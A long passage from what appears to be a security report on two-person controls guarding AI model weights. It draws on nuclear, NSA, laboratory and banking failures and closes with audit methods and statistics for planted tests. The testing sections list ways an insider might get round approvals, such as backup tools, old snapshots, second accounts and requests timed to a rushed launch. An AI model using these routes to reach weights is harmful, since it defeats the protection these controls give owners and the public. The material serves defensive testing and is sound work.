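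The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The missiles hang in sets of six on frames called pylons, and the bomber was to carry two. Shortly before the flight, staff at Minot replaced one of the planned pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the documents crews used every day. The crews therefore collected a pylon from the old list, and its missiles still had their warheads.

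The procedure had four chances to catch the mistake:

1. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check every weapon inside before anyone did anything else. It did not do so properly.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them away. It was already connecting the trailer while the breakout crew was still at work.
3. The bomber's crew chief had to check them again on delivery, and did not.
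4. The flight crew had to check every missile on both pylons. It inspected only one pylon, the one with no warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

The four checks were far from independent. The crews probably all believed that the job involved no warheads, and each could assume that an earlier group had checked.

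The shortcuts began before the flight. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews routinely started the next job before finishing it to save time. Minot had once marked pylons without warheads by putting placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Bomber units had also stopped signing for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. Some crew members did not think "verify" on their checklist required them to look at the missile. Nobody above the base's own command had properly reviewed these changes, and inspectors had missed them.

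The board's task force put much of the blame on a long decline in attention since the Cold War. Units with nuclear weapons had taken on other missions, headquarters had lost staff, and the military had come to place less value on nuclear work and the people who did it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on interviews and judgment. The report does not compare the workload at Minot with the number of checks that crews skipped.

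The outdated list is the problem most likely to recur with model weights. A team might change which model it plans to destroy and forget to update the work order. Checking the weights' fingerprint against the current order would catch this, if someone does it.

### Missile crews in 2013 and 2014

Two officers staff each underground launch center for American land-based missiles in 24-hour shifts. One may sleep, but only while the blast door is shut. In October 2013 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Air Force had punished officers in two cases that year for leaving the door open while a crewmate slept. Launch officers told the AP that it happened more often. The roster still showed two people at each site, but only one was awake and the door was open to intruders.

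A larger scandal followed in January 2014 at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where launch officers had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force suspected 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers of cheating or of knowing about it. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated perfect scores as a condition for promotion. Dozens of officers apparently kept quiet, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on colleagues to report each other, though they might have reported something much more serious than cheating, such as misuse of a weapon.

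Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an outside review led by two retired officers, General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey. Welch had also led the Minot inquiry, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force’s nuclear unit*. The 2014 review described too few people, worn-out equipment, low morale and a culture of constant inspection in which small errors could end a career. Maintenance teams at three missile bases had to share one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent between bases by courier.

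Earlier attempts at reform may have caused some of this pressure. Welch told senators in 2008 that inspections had become too narrow to show whether units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Three and a half years after the flight, his task force recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. A developer that adds audits after a missed check should count the hours those audits take from the people who do the checking.

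### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 and killed seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets in a way the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and approved the next flight. After enough safe landings, they expected some damage. Vaughan argued that they had not knowingly broken the rules. Each decision was a small step from the last, and the steps added up to a risk nobody would have accepted at the start.

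The Minot incident partly fits this pattern. Starting to tow during a check became normal because nothing had gone wrong. But the shuttle engineers had damaged seals to examine, whereas a skipped check leaves nothing to see until something goes wrong that the check would have caught. People can therefore drift further from a two-person rule with less discussion.

People who borrow Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" often leave out the schedules and budgets that her book emphasizes. The drift then looks like a bad attitude that training could fix, even when the real problem is that two people are doing the work of four. The theory also doesn't explain deliberate rule-breaking, such as sharing test answers or stealing drugs. Organizations drop pointless steps all the time without harm, and the theory, which was developed by looking back at a disaster, gives no way to tell in advance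 which dropped step will turn out to be dangerous.

### A quorum with people missing

The earlier calculations for a two-of-three rule assumed that each custodian was reachable 90% of the time. Holidays, illness and a launch could easily reduce that to 70%. The chance of reaching at least two custodians would then be 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, so about one request in five would stall. A company with 50 requests a year would have about 11 delays instead of one or two. If it had ten real emergencies a year, it would lack a quorum about twice a year instead of once every three and a half years, and emergency access would start to feel routine.

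The last column of the table again assumes a 2% chance that an attacker controls any given custodian.

| Quorum | Available at 90% | Available at 70% | Compromised if one custodian is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 78.4% | 4% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 83.7% | 0.23% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 96.9% | 7.8% |
| 3-of-7 | 99.98% | 97.1% | 0.57% |

Three-of-five looked best in normal times, but its availability is poor during a staff shortage. Two-of-five restores availability but nearly doubles the insider risk. Three-of-seven does well on both, but the company has to vet four more people than under two-of-three and find a third approver for every request.

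Waiting also helps. If a stalled two-of-three request could be retried the next day, and absences on the two days were unrelated, only about 5% would fail twice. But someone on holiday today is usually on holiday tomorrow, so the true figure would be higher.

### How ICANN shortened its ceremony in 2020

ICANN faced a sudden shortage of this kind in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel and its crypto officers, who live in different countries, could not fly in. It could not postpone the ceremony indefinitely, because the signatures on the internet's root key expire, after which many computers can no longer look up addresses.

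ICANN changed the procedure openly. In April a few of its staff met at the California site. Officers had sent in their deposit box keys beforehand so that staff could take out the smart cards for them, and the officers followed the ceremony by video. The group also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

This removed some protection. For one day, ICANN staff handled both the modules and the officers' cards, and an officer watching from home could object but could not withhold a card. Signing further ahead also left more unused signatures for an attacker to steal.

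At Minot, crews had gradually weakened their procedure without approval, so nobody knew which checks remained. ICANN announced its changes, kept the script and the cameras, and partly made up for what it dropped. It also had several weeks to prepare, which a developer responding to a theft in progress would not have.

### A launch week and an urgent deletion

AI developers have not published approval records from a launch, so the following is inference from hospitals and nuclear forces.

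Suppose a company has to copy a new model to ten data centers in three days. It uses a two-of-three rule, but one custodian is traveling and another is helping with the launch. Requests arrive at night, in the middle of other work, and from colleagues who are anxious about the deadline. The timing and pressure are more of a problem than the amount of work, since even 50 requests at five minutes each would take each approver only about four hours.

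On the first evening of a rushed launch, the approver asks the engineer for a summary instead of opening the project plan. By the second evening, the approver is approving requests from a phone within seconds. The traveling custodian leaves a smart card and PIN with a colleague just in case, so one person now holds two shares. On the last day, a manager grants the deployment software an exception until the launch is over. Afterwards everyone is tired and the exception causes no trouble, so it stays. A thief familiar with the company would file a request that week, because one more destination on the list would look ordinary.

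In the 24-drive procedure, reading the fingerprints can take nearly seven hours, and the servers must be without power for two separate one-hour periods. A team with an urgent deletion due that evening will want to do steps in parallel, as the Minot crews did. The operator might erase the master key while the witness is still comparing the list of copies with the logs, before anyone has noticed that another model depends on the same key. The recovery test is also easy to skip, because it comes last and usually finds nothing.

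Most of this hurry is avoidable. Once one person has cut off access to the weights, the destruction can wait until later in the week, when a rested witness is available.

### Remedies and what they cost

Adding custodians fixes a shortage directly, but vetting them takes months, and each one is another person an attacker could bribe or hack. A simpler first step is to make the existing custodians easier to reach. Parikh's hospital did this by moving a cabinet. A developer could do it with a duty roster that leaves out the traveling executive and the launch team.

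**Fewer gated actions.** A company can pre-approve launch copies as it does automatic ones, by having two people spend an hour on a single list before the launch. This removes dozens of hurried decisions, but a mistake in the list affects every copy, so the two people have to review it well before the deadline. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly advises hospitals to require double-checks mainly where the risk is higher.

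**Enforced delay.** The software could refuse any approval in the first minute after it displays a request. That would prevent instant approvals, but people could wait out the minute without checking anything. A better version would hide the request until the approver types in the destination, which forces them to look it up independently. The Sydney cabinet similarly made nurses count the drugs before they could see the recorded balance, and one nurse felt that people checked more carefully as a result. At two minutes each, 50 copies a year would take less than two hours. The 24-hour wait that RAND proposes for changes to the weight interface could also apply to any new site, but it would sometimes delay a launch.

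A company can agree on a reduced procedure before a staff shortage happens. It might drop from three approvers to two, or let a witness watch by video, but keep the independent check of the destination and the ban on one person filling two roles. The company then has a second procedure to write and practice, and an attacker could cause an outage to bring the weaker rules into force. Starting the reduced procedure should therefore require two people from outside the team that wants it, and someone should recheck every action taken under it once staff return. The software should also end it on a fixed date, because people are unlikely to hurry to bring back the slower rules after a shortage.

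## What audits and inspections have found

Most organizations with two-person controls keep their inspection results private. The longest public record comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which stores intercepted foreign communications in guarded computer rooms. This record covers a rule much like the one a developer would need for the servers that hold its weights.

### Two-person access at the NSA

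Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from National Security Agency (NSA) systems. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, responded by ordering two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). This was one of 40 reforms called Secure the Net. The NSA was supposed to finish all of them by June 2015, and that month it told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

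Congress wanted an outside check on the NSA's reforms, so the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of them from January through July 2016 and visited four sites. It chose the seven that mattered most for insider threats. Its report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was originally classified, and long passages are redacted in the public version.

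| Reform | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New system of access levels for administrators | Effective |
| Count of administrators across the agency | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centers | Partial: no guidance on managing keys, unlocked racks |
| Extra login checks for administrators | Partial: did not cover all high-risk users |
| Software to monitor people with special access | Not effective |
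| Fewer people with special access | Not effective: the number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable drives | Not effective: the number rose |

The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites: NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. Staff had followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the rooms, but the agency did not watch the people and equipment inside closely enough. When a rack is unlocked, the only safeguard against one visitor reaching the machines is that the other is watching. The finding does not show that anyone was alone in a room or took anything.

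The agency had marked as complete both reforms meant to reduce the number of trusted people. Before the leak, it did not know how many people had special access. The figure it reported in June 2013 came from a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. It then removed special access from some users, made them reapply, and treated the new total as a reduction. It marked the work complete in July 2013, but the total kept rising until at least May 2016.

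Officials had a similar problem counting the people who could move data on removable drives. Their list had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so they used an estimate they admitted they could not support. In early 2014 they made everyone reapply, received fewer requests than the estimate, and counted the difference as a cut. The number of approved people then grew for the next 12 months.

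Officials also told the auditors that in some cases they had declared a reform complete before writing the internal report on it. Those files would have contained a report for each finished reform, with no sign that it was written after the declaration.

The agency's chief information officer defended the approach as a quick reaction to an emergency, and argued that no set of measures can remove all risk from insiders. The auditors agreed on both points but did not change their conclusion. Acting before planning was reasonable in June 2013, when another leak might have been under way. The emergency is a weaker excuse for 2015, because the agency had had two years to work out how to measure its progress. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016.

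### The same finding, year after year

In July 2018 the agency's own inspector general, which is separate from the Defense Department's, published its first unclassified report. It listed two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms as not properly implemented. The inspector general repeated the finding for the six months to March 2019 (Defense One, *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls*, 2019), the six months to September 2019 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, *Semi-Annual Report to Congress*), and September 2021 (ClearanceJobs, 2022). The NSA Office of the Inspector General used almost the same sentence in March 2022 and again that September, nine years after the original order.

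| Six months ending | Two-person access | Open recommendations on all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Not properly implemented | 699 |
| March 2019 | Not properly implemented | 596 |
| September 2019 | Not properly implemented | 513 |
| March 2022 | Not properly implemented | 677 |
| September 2022 | Not properly implemented | 561 |
| September 2025 | Not described | 258 |

The repetition could mean that the agency made no progress, or that some sites fixed the problem while inspectors kept finding it at others. The reports give no number of sites, so readers cannot tell how widespread the problem was. At least part of the 2016 problem seems to have persisted. In 2022 inspectors reported unsecured equipment racks at the NSA office that serves two US military commands, North American Aerospace Defense Command and Northern Command. They also found that staff there were running the equipment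 rooms unofficially.

ClearanceJobs reports that the agency's inspector general found too few people to carry out another two-person check, the validation of some surveillance targets.

Outsiders can learn much less from the NSA Office of the Inspector General's reports after September 2022. Its report for March 2023 listed open recommendations by date and number, without describing them, apparently because the reporting rules had changed. Earlier reports had to summarize significant outstanding recommendations, while later ones have to list every recommendation that the agency has not completed.

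The NSA Office of the Inspector General still used this format in its report for September 2025. By then the number of open recommendations had fallen to 258, the oldest from March 2011. An outside accounting firm had tested the agency's information security program and made 13 findings. The firm concluded that the program did not meet the government's definition of effective because managers did not apply security policies consistently. The report does not mention two-person access. The office released its next report, *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), on May 29, 2026.

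There appears to be no public record that the agency closed the finding. It may have, since it closed hundreds of recommendations between 2022 and 2025, but the disappearance of the sentence is not evidence that it did.

The NSA's experience is in some ways hard for a developer to apply, because the agency has many sites, some inside other organizations' buildings, while a developer might keep its weights in a handful of rooms. But the NSA also had a direct order from its director, a recent disaster to motivate it, and Congress asking for results. A company with none of these should not assume that its staff follow an announced rule in every room.

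### Keys, disks, vials and drives

Two-person access rules govern who can reach an item. Records of custody and destruction are supposed to show where the item is or that it no longer exists, but in four well-known cases they were wrong.

| Case | According to the records | In fact | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy cipher keys, to 1985 | Keys in custody until destroyed | Soviet intelligence had photographs | The spy's former wife told the FBI |
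| Los Alamos, 2004 | Two classified disks missing | The disks had never existed | A six-month investigation |
| Smallpox, 2014 | All known virus in two approved laboratories | Six vials in a third | Staff were packing for a move |
| Morgan Stanley, 2016 | Old equipment wiped | Some drives still held customers' data | A buyer looked at what was on them |

**The Walker spy ring.** John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. In the 1970s he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman whose duties included looking after keys. Many of the keys were printed lists of cipher machine settings. The two men photographed them, and Walker passed the film to Soviet agents. Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1985, told American officials that the ring had let Moscow read more than a million messages.

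A photographed list is still in the safe at the next inventory. When its period of use ends, two honest people can burn it and sign an accurate destruction form. The form can help reveal that a custodian kept the original, but Walker and Whitworth had photographs and didn't need to keep it. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after his former wife reported him. He had been spying for about 17 years, and neither the Navy's inventories nor its destruction reports had exposed him.

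Two-person integrity would have to cover such a key from the day it arrives, so that no custodian ever has a chance to photograph it while alone.

Weights are harder to protect than the Navy's keys in one respect, because a thief has to copy them only once. The Navy changed its keys constantly, so the spy ring had to keep photographing and delivering new ones, and each delivery was another chance to get caught.

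In July 2004 staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, could not find two removable disks that their inventory listed as holding classified data. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory and blamed employees for ignoring security rules. Investigators concluded in January 2005 that the two disks had never existed. Somebody had issued 12 bar codes for a set of disks that needed only ten, and the two spare codes had ended up on the master list. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from more than $100 million to more than $300 million.

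A developer's inventory could easily end up with entries for copies that don't exist. A job that copies a model to a new server may be listed when it starts, then fail halfway and leave nothing usable. Months later, the team preparing to destroy the model finds 24 drives and 25 entries, and has to treat the gap as a possible theft, as Los Alamos did. It would be better to add a copy to the inventory only after a machine has read it and computed its fingerprint. Interrupted jobs still need to be recorded, in a separate record, because a partial copy can be dangerous too.

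False alarms can also lead people to dismiss real ones. After a few phantom entries, an operator is likely to assume the next missing drive is another clerical error, and the easiest way to make the numbers agree is to delete its line from the list.

Serial numbers reduce such confusion but don't prevent it. In 2019 the NSA's inspector general audited the agency's guns, which are easy to number and count. The official database had listed the wrong location for more than 100 of them for 11 months. Since 2012, staff traveling to or from hostile areas had also lost five firearms and mislaid seven others that they later recovered, and the agency had not reported any of these cases as it should have.

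After smallpox was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the remaining virus in only two places, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a laboratory in Russia. On July 1, 2014, government scientists in Bethesda, Maryland, were clearing a cold storage room before a move when they found boxes of old vials. Six were labeled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus, and seem to date from the 1950s. The laboratory had passed from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972, and the boxes had apparently stayed where they were.

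The CDC found live virus in two of the six vials and destroyed the material in early 2015 while representatives of the World Health Organization watched. The witnessing was sound because the witnesses came from outside the organization and everyone knew what was in the vials. But the witnesses could vouch only for those six. NIH found more forgotten material by searching its other laboratories in the weeks after the vials were discovered. The search turned up several more dangerous substances in the wrong places, including a bottle of ricin about a century old.

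The people who had filled the vials had left long before, and no current employee had reason to think about the vials. An AI developer will face the problem of forgotten copies sooner than a virus laboratory did, because AI researchers change jobs often and companies reorganize their teams every year or two. The best time to ask researchers about private copies of the weights is before they leave. An office move or a change of cloud host is also a good time, since somebody has to go through every cupboard and account anyway.

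Morgan Stanley closed two American data centers in 2016. To clear out the equipment, it used a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers. The movers sold thousands of the bank's devices, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. Morgan Stanley later told customers it had believed the devices were wiped. It learned otherwise when a technology consultant in Oklahoma, who had bought some of the drives, wrote to say he could read them.

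The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in October 2020 for supervising its contractors poorly and not keeping a proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. In September 2022 the SEC fined the bank another $35 million over failures that had put the data of about 15 million customers at risk. By then the bank had recovered some of the devices, but not most.

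The bank also could not find 42 of the old servers it had replaced in its branches. Their built-in encryption should have made the loss harmless, but the SEC found that the bank had left it switched off for years. A server listed as "encrypted" in an asset register may only be capable of encryption. Anyone planning to rely on cryptographic erasure should check whether encryption is on and when it was turned on.

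The Morgan Stanley case is the closest of the four to what AI developers do every month. Data centers constantly replace failed and outdated hardware, usually through contractors who pass it on to other contractors, whereas a ceremony for 24 drives is rare. A broken drive from a training cluster can hold part of a model in readable form. A developer whose only evidence of destruction is a disposal company's invoice has about as little assurance that the drive was destroyed as the bank had before the letter from Oklahoma.

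### What AI developers have made public

No AI developer has published a failure rate for its two-person controls. Outsiders do not know how often approvers refuse requests for access to weights, how often later reviewers judge an approval wrong, how many exceptions are open, or how often anyone uses emergency access.

Anthropic has disclosed the most. In May 2025 it described its two-party control as one of more than 100 new security measures, and said its first version of the whole package would almost certainly not be perfect. It still planned to reduce exceptions and bypasses, track more clearly whether staff resolve exceptions on time, and fix risks sooner after they appear. The company did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any applied to the two-party control.

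Any company with 100 new controls will have some systems that cannot comply yet, so admitting to exceptions is not a sign that Anthropic does worse than its competitors. A developer that mentions no exceptions may not be counting them.

Anthropic also reported that outside auditors reviewed an early design of the new controls and made what the company called important suggestions, which it did not describe. The company said it holds general security certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests over several months whether a company's stated controls worked. It also said that it hires specialists to simulate attacks and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. The staffing figure measures only effort. The certifications are better evidence, but they cover the company's general security, and the public cannot use them to judge how the two-party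 control performed.

Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. An auditor could therefore correctly find that the company had met the standard even if an engineer who was allowed to request access had used a false justification to steal a model.

In November 2025 a critic outside the company argued that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in their own data centers, and Microsoft had just agreed to do the same. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have unlimited physical access to the machines, and very few computers can protect data from someone with that access. The critic thought such a theft unlikely and did not call the arrangement reckless, but objected that Anthropic had promised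 protection it could not deliver.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applies the same protections wherever its models run and has made no exceptions for cloud hosts, but would not discuss particular partners. A colleague said instead that the policy did not cover this threat because it excluded sophisticated insiders. The critic and the colleague disagreed over who counts as an insider. The critic, and others the critic had asked, took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The colleague took it to include people at partner companies with authorized access to the weights, but could not explain why the policy referred instead to access to the *systems* that process them.

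Another participant defended the cloud companies, saying that Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators cannot read customers' data. The participant added that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that such designs fail against someone who can take the hardware apart. The gaps in AI chips' physical protection, described earlier, give the critic's claim some support.

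The critic has a good case on the policy's wording. If the hosts' staff don't count as insiders, the policy promised protection against them, but Anthropic has published nothing that would let an outsider verify that protection. If they do count as insiders, the policy promised much less than most readers would have thought. The claim that a host could extract the weights without much difficulty is less certain, because it depends on details of the hosts' hardware that neither side could discuss in public. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

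The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about two-person controls. Reports on the break-in at OpenAI and on the arrest of one of its engineers do not indicate that a second approver stopped, missed or even saw a request for weights. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide more, but only if the auditors examine individual approvals and publish what they find.

### What compliance records leave out

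Inspections usually report the number of failures, which means little without knowing how often people did the job properly. ExecutiveGov describes a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, on companies that handle classified US defense work. The agency that inspects these companies carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year and recorded 815 violations, or about 18 for every 100 reviews. Nearly 60% of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system, and 11.5% involved improper storage. These figures are useful for deciding what to train people on, but they can't be used to calculate how often employees mishandle secret documents, because nobody counts the documents they lock away correctly.

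Inspectors also tend to go where they expect trouble. The Defense Department's auditors went to the NSA because of the Snowden leak, and they picked the reforms that worried them most. They found unlocked racks at three of the four sites they visited, but they did not choose those sites at random, so the 75% rate can't be generalized to the whole agency. Even if the sample had been random, the same result would have been consistent with any true share from about 19% to 99%.

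This habit makes published failure rates higher than those in normal practice, while undetected failures make them lower. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so they may not cancel out.

A company that audits more thoroughly will also find more problems. Suppose two companies each approve 1,000 requests in a year. At the first, approvers skip the check 100 times, but the auditor looks only for missing signatures and reports two problems. At the second, approvers skip the check 20 times, and software that measures how long they spent on each request catches 15 of those cases. The second company reports more than seven times as many problems, although its approvers skipped a fifth as many checks. A regulator that based penalties on these counts would reward weak audits.

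A good security rating may also fail to reflect weaknesses in two-person control. In September 2022 the NSA's inspector general rated the agency's management of identities and access as "consistently implemented", the third of five levels. The same report listed two-person access to data centers as not properly implemented. The findings are compatible because the rating came from a standard set of questions about information security in general.

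A log can also name the wrong person. An NSA inspector general investigation, closed by March 2023, found that a senior executive had given an assistant the passwords to the executive's account on a classified system, and that the assistant had used the account for administrative work. The system's records would have attributed that work to the executive. If those two people had been the requester and the approver for a copy of a model, the assistant could have filled both roles alone, and the log would still have listed both names.

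Records are better evidence that a control failed than that it worked. An empty signature box or an open rack is direct evidence of a lapse, but a completed box could mean a careful check, a careless one or a forged one. An apparent failure can also be a false alarm, as at Los Alamos, but that alarm led to an investigation, which a record that looks complete would not.

Suppose a developer makes 50 copies of its models in a year, and approvers sign five of the requests without reading them. An auditor reviews all 50 requests and has a one-in-five chance of recognizing each unread approval. The chance that the auditor misses all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten unread approvals, the auditor would still miss all of them about 11% of the time.

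## Testing whether the controls still work

A signed approval doesn't show whether the approver checked the request, so someone has to submit a bad request and see whether anyone refuses it. AI developers' security certificates are based mostly on other evidence, and a security chief should know how much that evidence shows before paying for more.

### What an audit can establish

An auditor can ask whether a control exists, whether its design is sound, and whether it worked over a given period. Each question needs different evidence when the control is a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights.

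| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A written policy and an approval page | An administrator can copy the file without using the page |
| Is the design sound? | A review of the code, the permissions and every other route to the weights | Approvers sign without reading |
| Did it work over a period? | Approvals, storage logs and test results from the whole period | Lapses that the auditor did not sample |

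SOC 2 is an American standard under which accountants report on a service company's controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the accountant gives an opinion on whether management describes the system fairly and whether the controls are suitably designed. Some reports also cover how well the controls operated, and list the tests and their results. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that a Type 1 report covers only design, while for a Type 2 report the auditor examines a sample of days across the period the report covers.

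A Type 2 report can provide evidence about two-person control if management's description includes that control, but the report might cover only the systems that handle customers' data. The auditor's sample can also miss a bypass. If the auditor examines 25 of 250 working days, the sample has a 10% chance of including a bypass that happened on a single day. Anyone who can get the full report should check whether it covers the machines that hold the weights, how many access requests the auditor examined, and how many of those failed the test.

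ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages its security risks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics*, a company can hold the certificate with very few controls if it accepts most of its risks and documents those decisions. A separate Statement of Applicability sets out the scope, but it may not be public. IBM's *ISO 27001* page, for example, publishes the company's certificates but treats the statements as confidential and provides them on request. The ISO 27001 certificate that Anthropic held in 2025 therefore adds little to what outsiders know about its two-party control.

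### Five tests

Two people outside the teams that handle the weights should authorize each test in writing, and someone outside the company should hold a copy of the plan. Otherwise, someone caught stealing the weights could claim to be running a test.

A tester plants requests that a careful approver should refuse. One might name a destination that differs from an approved site by a single character, and another might cite a project that ended last month. Some should come from the approver's own manager. The copy service blocks these requests even if both approvals arrive, but the approver sees nothing unusual. The tester also needs to include some legitimate requests that look odd, because an approver who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

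**Attempts to avoid the second approval.** Testers try to reach the weights alone, through a backup tool, an old snapshot, a second account or a change to the approver list. Their target should be a decoy file of random numbers with the same protection as the weights, so that a successful test doesn't expose a model. One success proves that a bypass exists, and the bypass will probably keep working until someone closes it. Failure shows only that the testers found no bypass in the time they had.

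The company can automate tests of the known routes around the controls and rerun them after every change to the software or permissions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that small changes to settings can make an audit's conclusions out of date. They want a certificate to become invalid when something it depends on changes. For two-person control, such changes would include a new approval page or a new cloud host.

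In a surprise recount, an auditor checks storage drives against the inventory in both directions. The auditor can find missing drives by looking on the shelves for drives picked from the inventory, and unlisted drives by looking in the inventory for drives picked from the shelves. If one of 400 drives is missing, checking 40 at random has only a 10% chance of revealing it, so the auditor should count every drive that holds weights and sample only the others.

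**Recovery from erased drives.** A tester writes a recognizable file of random data to some spare drives and sends them through the normal disposal process. After staff sign the erasure record, the tester takes the drives back and a laboratory searches the chips for the file. The tester should retrieve some of the drives from the disposal contractor's premises, because Morgan Stanley lost control of its drives after they left the building. As with the recovery test during a destruction, the tester should sort the results by drive model.

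**Comparing the logs.** Software can check every logged event, so there is no need to sample. Each copy in the storage log should match an approval, and each key release should match an approved request. Each visit to the server room should show two badges going in and out together. A door log can't reveal that one person carried both badges, so someone should compare a few visits with the camera footage. Testers can also copy the decoy file without approval and time how long it takes for anyone to question the copy.

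### What airports found with planted threats

Airports have used planted tests on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. The tests also help keep screeners alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare.

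Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had one. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners at the X-ray machines caught 79% of the items. They caught a larger share of the planted images, and their average reached about 90% in the last year and a half.

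Planted images were thus easier to spot than real items, perhaps because some look artificial. The scores were still useful, since a screener who scored one standard deviation above average had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. The difficulty of the test mattered far more, as the odds of catching the item in the hardest covert tests were only about an eighth of those in the easiest.

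Scores on planted images rose over the four years, but the study couldn't establish why. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images (the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year). A developer should expect the same problem and retire any planted request that everyone catches. It should also record how hard each request was to catch, because easier tests can raise scores even when staff haven't improved.

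Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it planted nothing. An approver could make the same mistake by asking the test team whether a strange request is a test, and approving it when they say no. Approvers should report every suspicious request as if it were real.

The 79% figure does not predict how well people who approve copies of weights will perform, because screeners search cluttered pictures at speed, while an approver reads a few fields. The gap between planted and covert tests is more likely to apply to approvers, because a tester's invented request will rarely be as convincing as one a thief has spent months preparing.

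### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company plants 60 bad requests and approvers refuse them all. If approvers normally let through 5% of bad requests, the chance that they would refuse all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3 ÷ n for large n.

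| Tests with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One failure in 60 tests raises the limit to 7.7%. To support a claim of 5% with one failure, the company would need 93 tests, and it has to choose that number in advance. If it runs 60 tests and adds 33 more only when it sees one failure, a control that fails 5% of the time will pass 7% of the time. Discarding a bad round and starting again is worse. A control that fails 2% of the time has a 30% chance of getting through one round of 60 without a failure, and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in three rounds.

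A single failure can also be bad luck. Even if approvers miss only 1% of bad requests, they have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 tests. The company should investigate the failure but not conclude from it alone that the control is poor.

These figures apply only to requests like the planted ones, and to approvers as a group rather than individually. If five approvers share 60 planted requests equally, each sees 12, and an approver who catches all 12 could still miss more than a fifth of such requests over time. Using airport data, Buser and colleagues measured how reliably planted images distinguish individual screeners, on a scale from 0, where differences in their scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for one person call for at least 0.8, which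 took between 159 and 324 images. A developer won't be able to plant nearly that many copy requests per approver, so it should use the results to fix the procedure and not to punish approvers.

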